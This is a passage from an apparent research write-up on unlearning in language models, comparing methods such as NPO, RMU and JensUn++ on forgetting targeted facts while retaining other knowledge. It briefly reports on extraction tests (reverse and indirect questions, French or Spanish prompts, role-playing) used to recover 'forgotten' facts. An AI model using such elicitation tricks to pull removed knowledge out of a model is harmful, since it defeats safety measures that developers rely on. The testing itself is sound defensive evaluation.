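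| Method | Disaster facts known, narrower data | Retained, narrower data | Disaster facts known, SUITE data | Retained, SUITE data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 100 | 51.1 | 100 | 51.1 |
| Gradient difference | 16 | 23.8 | 4 | 45.2 |
| NPO | 96 | 40.8 | 12 | 39.8 |
| PDU | 92 | 39.5 | 36 | 46.8 |
| RMU | 100 | 46.9 | 100 | 49.8 |
| JensUn | 12 | 45.7 | 0 | 49.1 |
| JensUn++ | 4 | 47.1 | 0 | 50.5 |

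Every method except RMU forgot more with the SUITE data, and all except NPO also retained more. Much of the algorithms' apparent failure was therefore due to the data. After NPO, reverse questions revealed 92% of the facts when the narrower data was used, but none when the forget set included reverse questions. The forgetting also spread to indirect questions, which were never in training. Testing with indirect questions as well as direct ones raised the share of facts revealed after NPO only from 8% to 12%.

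The comparison changes the forget set and the retain set together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* makes the same general argument about retrieval. A developer often starts with one unwanted output and has to search for both the forget data and the retain data, and a better search can improve the best available trade-off between forgetting and retaining.

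JensUn++ shows that the algorithm still matters. For its refusal, it uses the model's own replies to questions about things that do not exist, such as "I am unable to verify this information." It also trains the model to switch to that refusal after starting to give the correct answer. On retain questions, it keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones and gives half the weight to the first token of the answer, because a wrong first token can make the rest of the answer wrong.

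At the start of training, the forget loss is large and the retain loss is near zero, so forgetting dominates the updates. Later the balance reverses. JensUn++ corrects for this by rescaling the forget loss:

$$L = \lambda_f\,\alpha\,L_f + \lambda_r\,L_r, \qquad \alpha \approx \frac{\lVert g_r\rVert}{\lVert g_f\rVert}$$

where $g_f$ and $g_r$ are now the gradients with respect to the scores of the output tokens. This makes the two pushes comparable in size, but it does not change the angle between them. The algorithm also pairs forget and retain questions of the same form, so the model has to rely on their content to tell them apart.

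Peleg and colleagues then removed all four topics one after another. On Llama 3.2 3B, JensUn++ left 3% of the facts recoverable and produced no gibberish. JensUn, the next best at forgetting, left 14% and answered 77% of the forget questions with gibberish. For every method, questions in French or Spanish, role-playing and other tricks raised the share of recovered facts by at most two percentage points. These results concern the elicitation standard. Under the deletion standard, the stock refusal would reveal that the model had undergone unlearning.

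Knowledge closest to the forgotten topics remained the hardest to protect. After the four removals with JensUn++, the score for other facts about the same subjects fell from 44.0% to 38.7% on Llama and from 38.7% to 29.3% on Ministral 3 3B.
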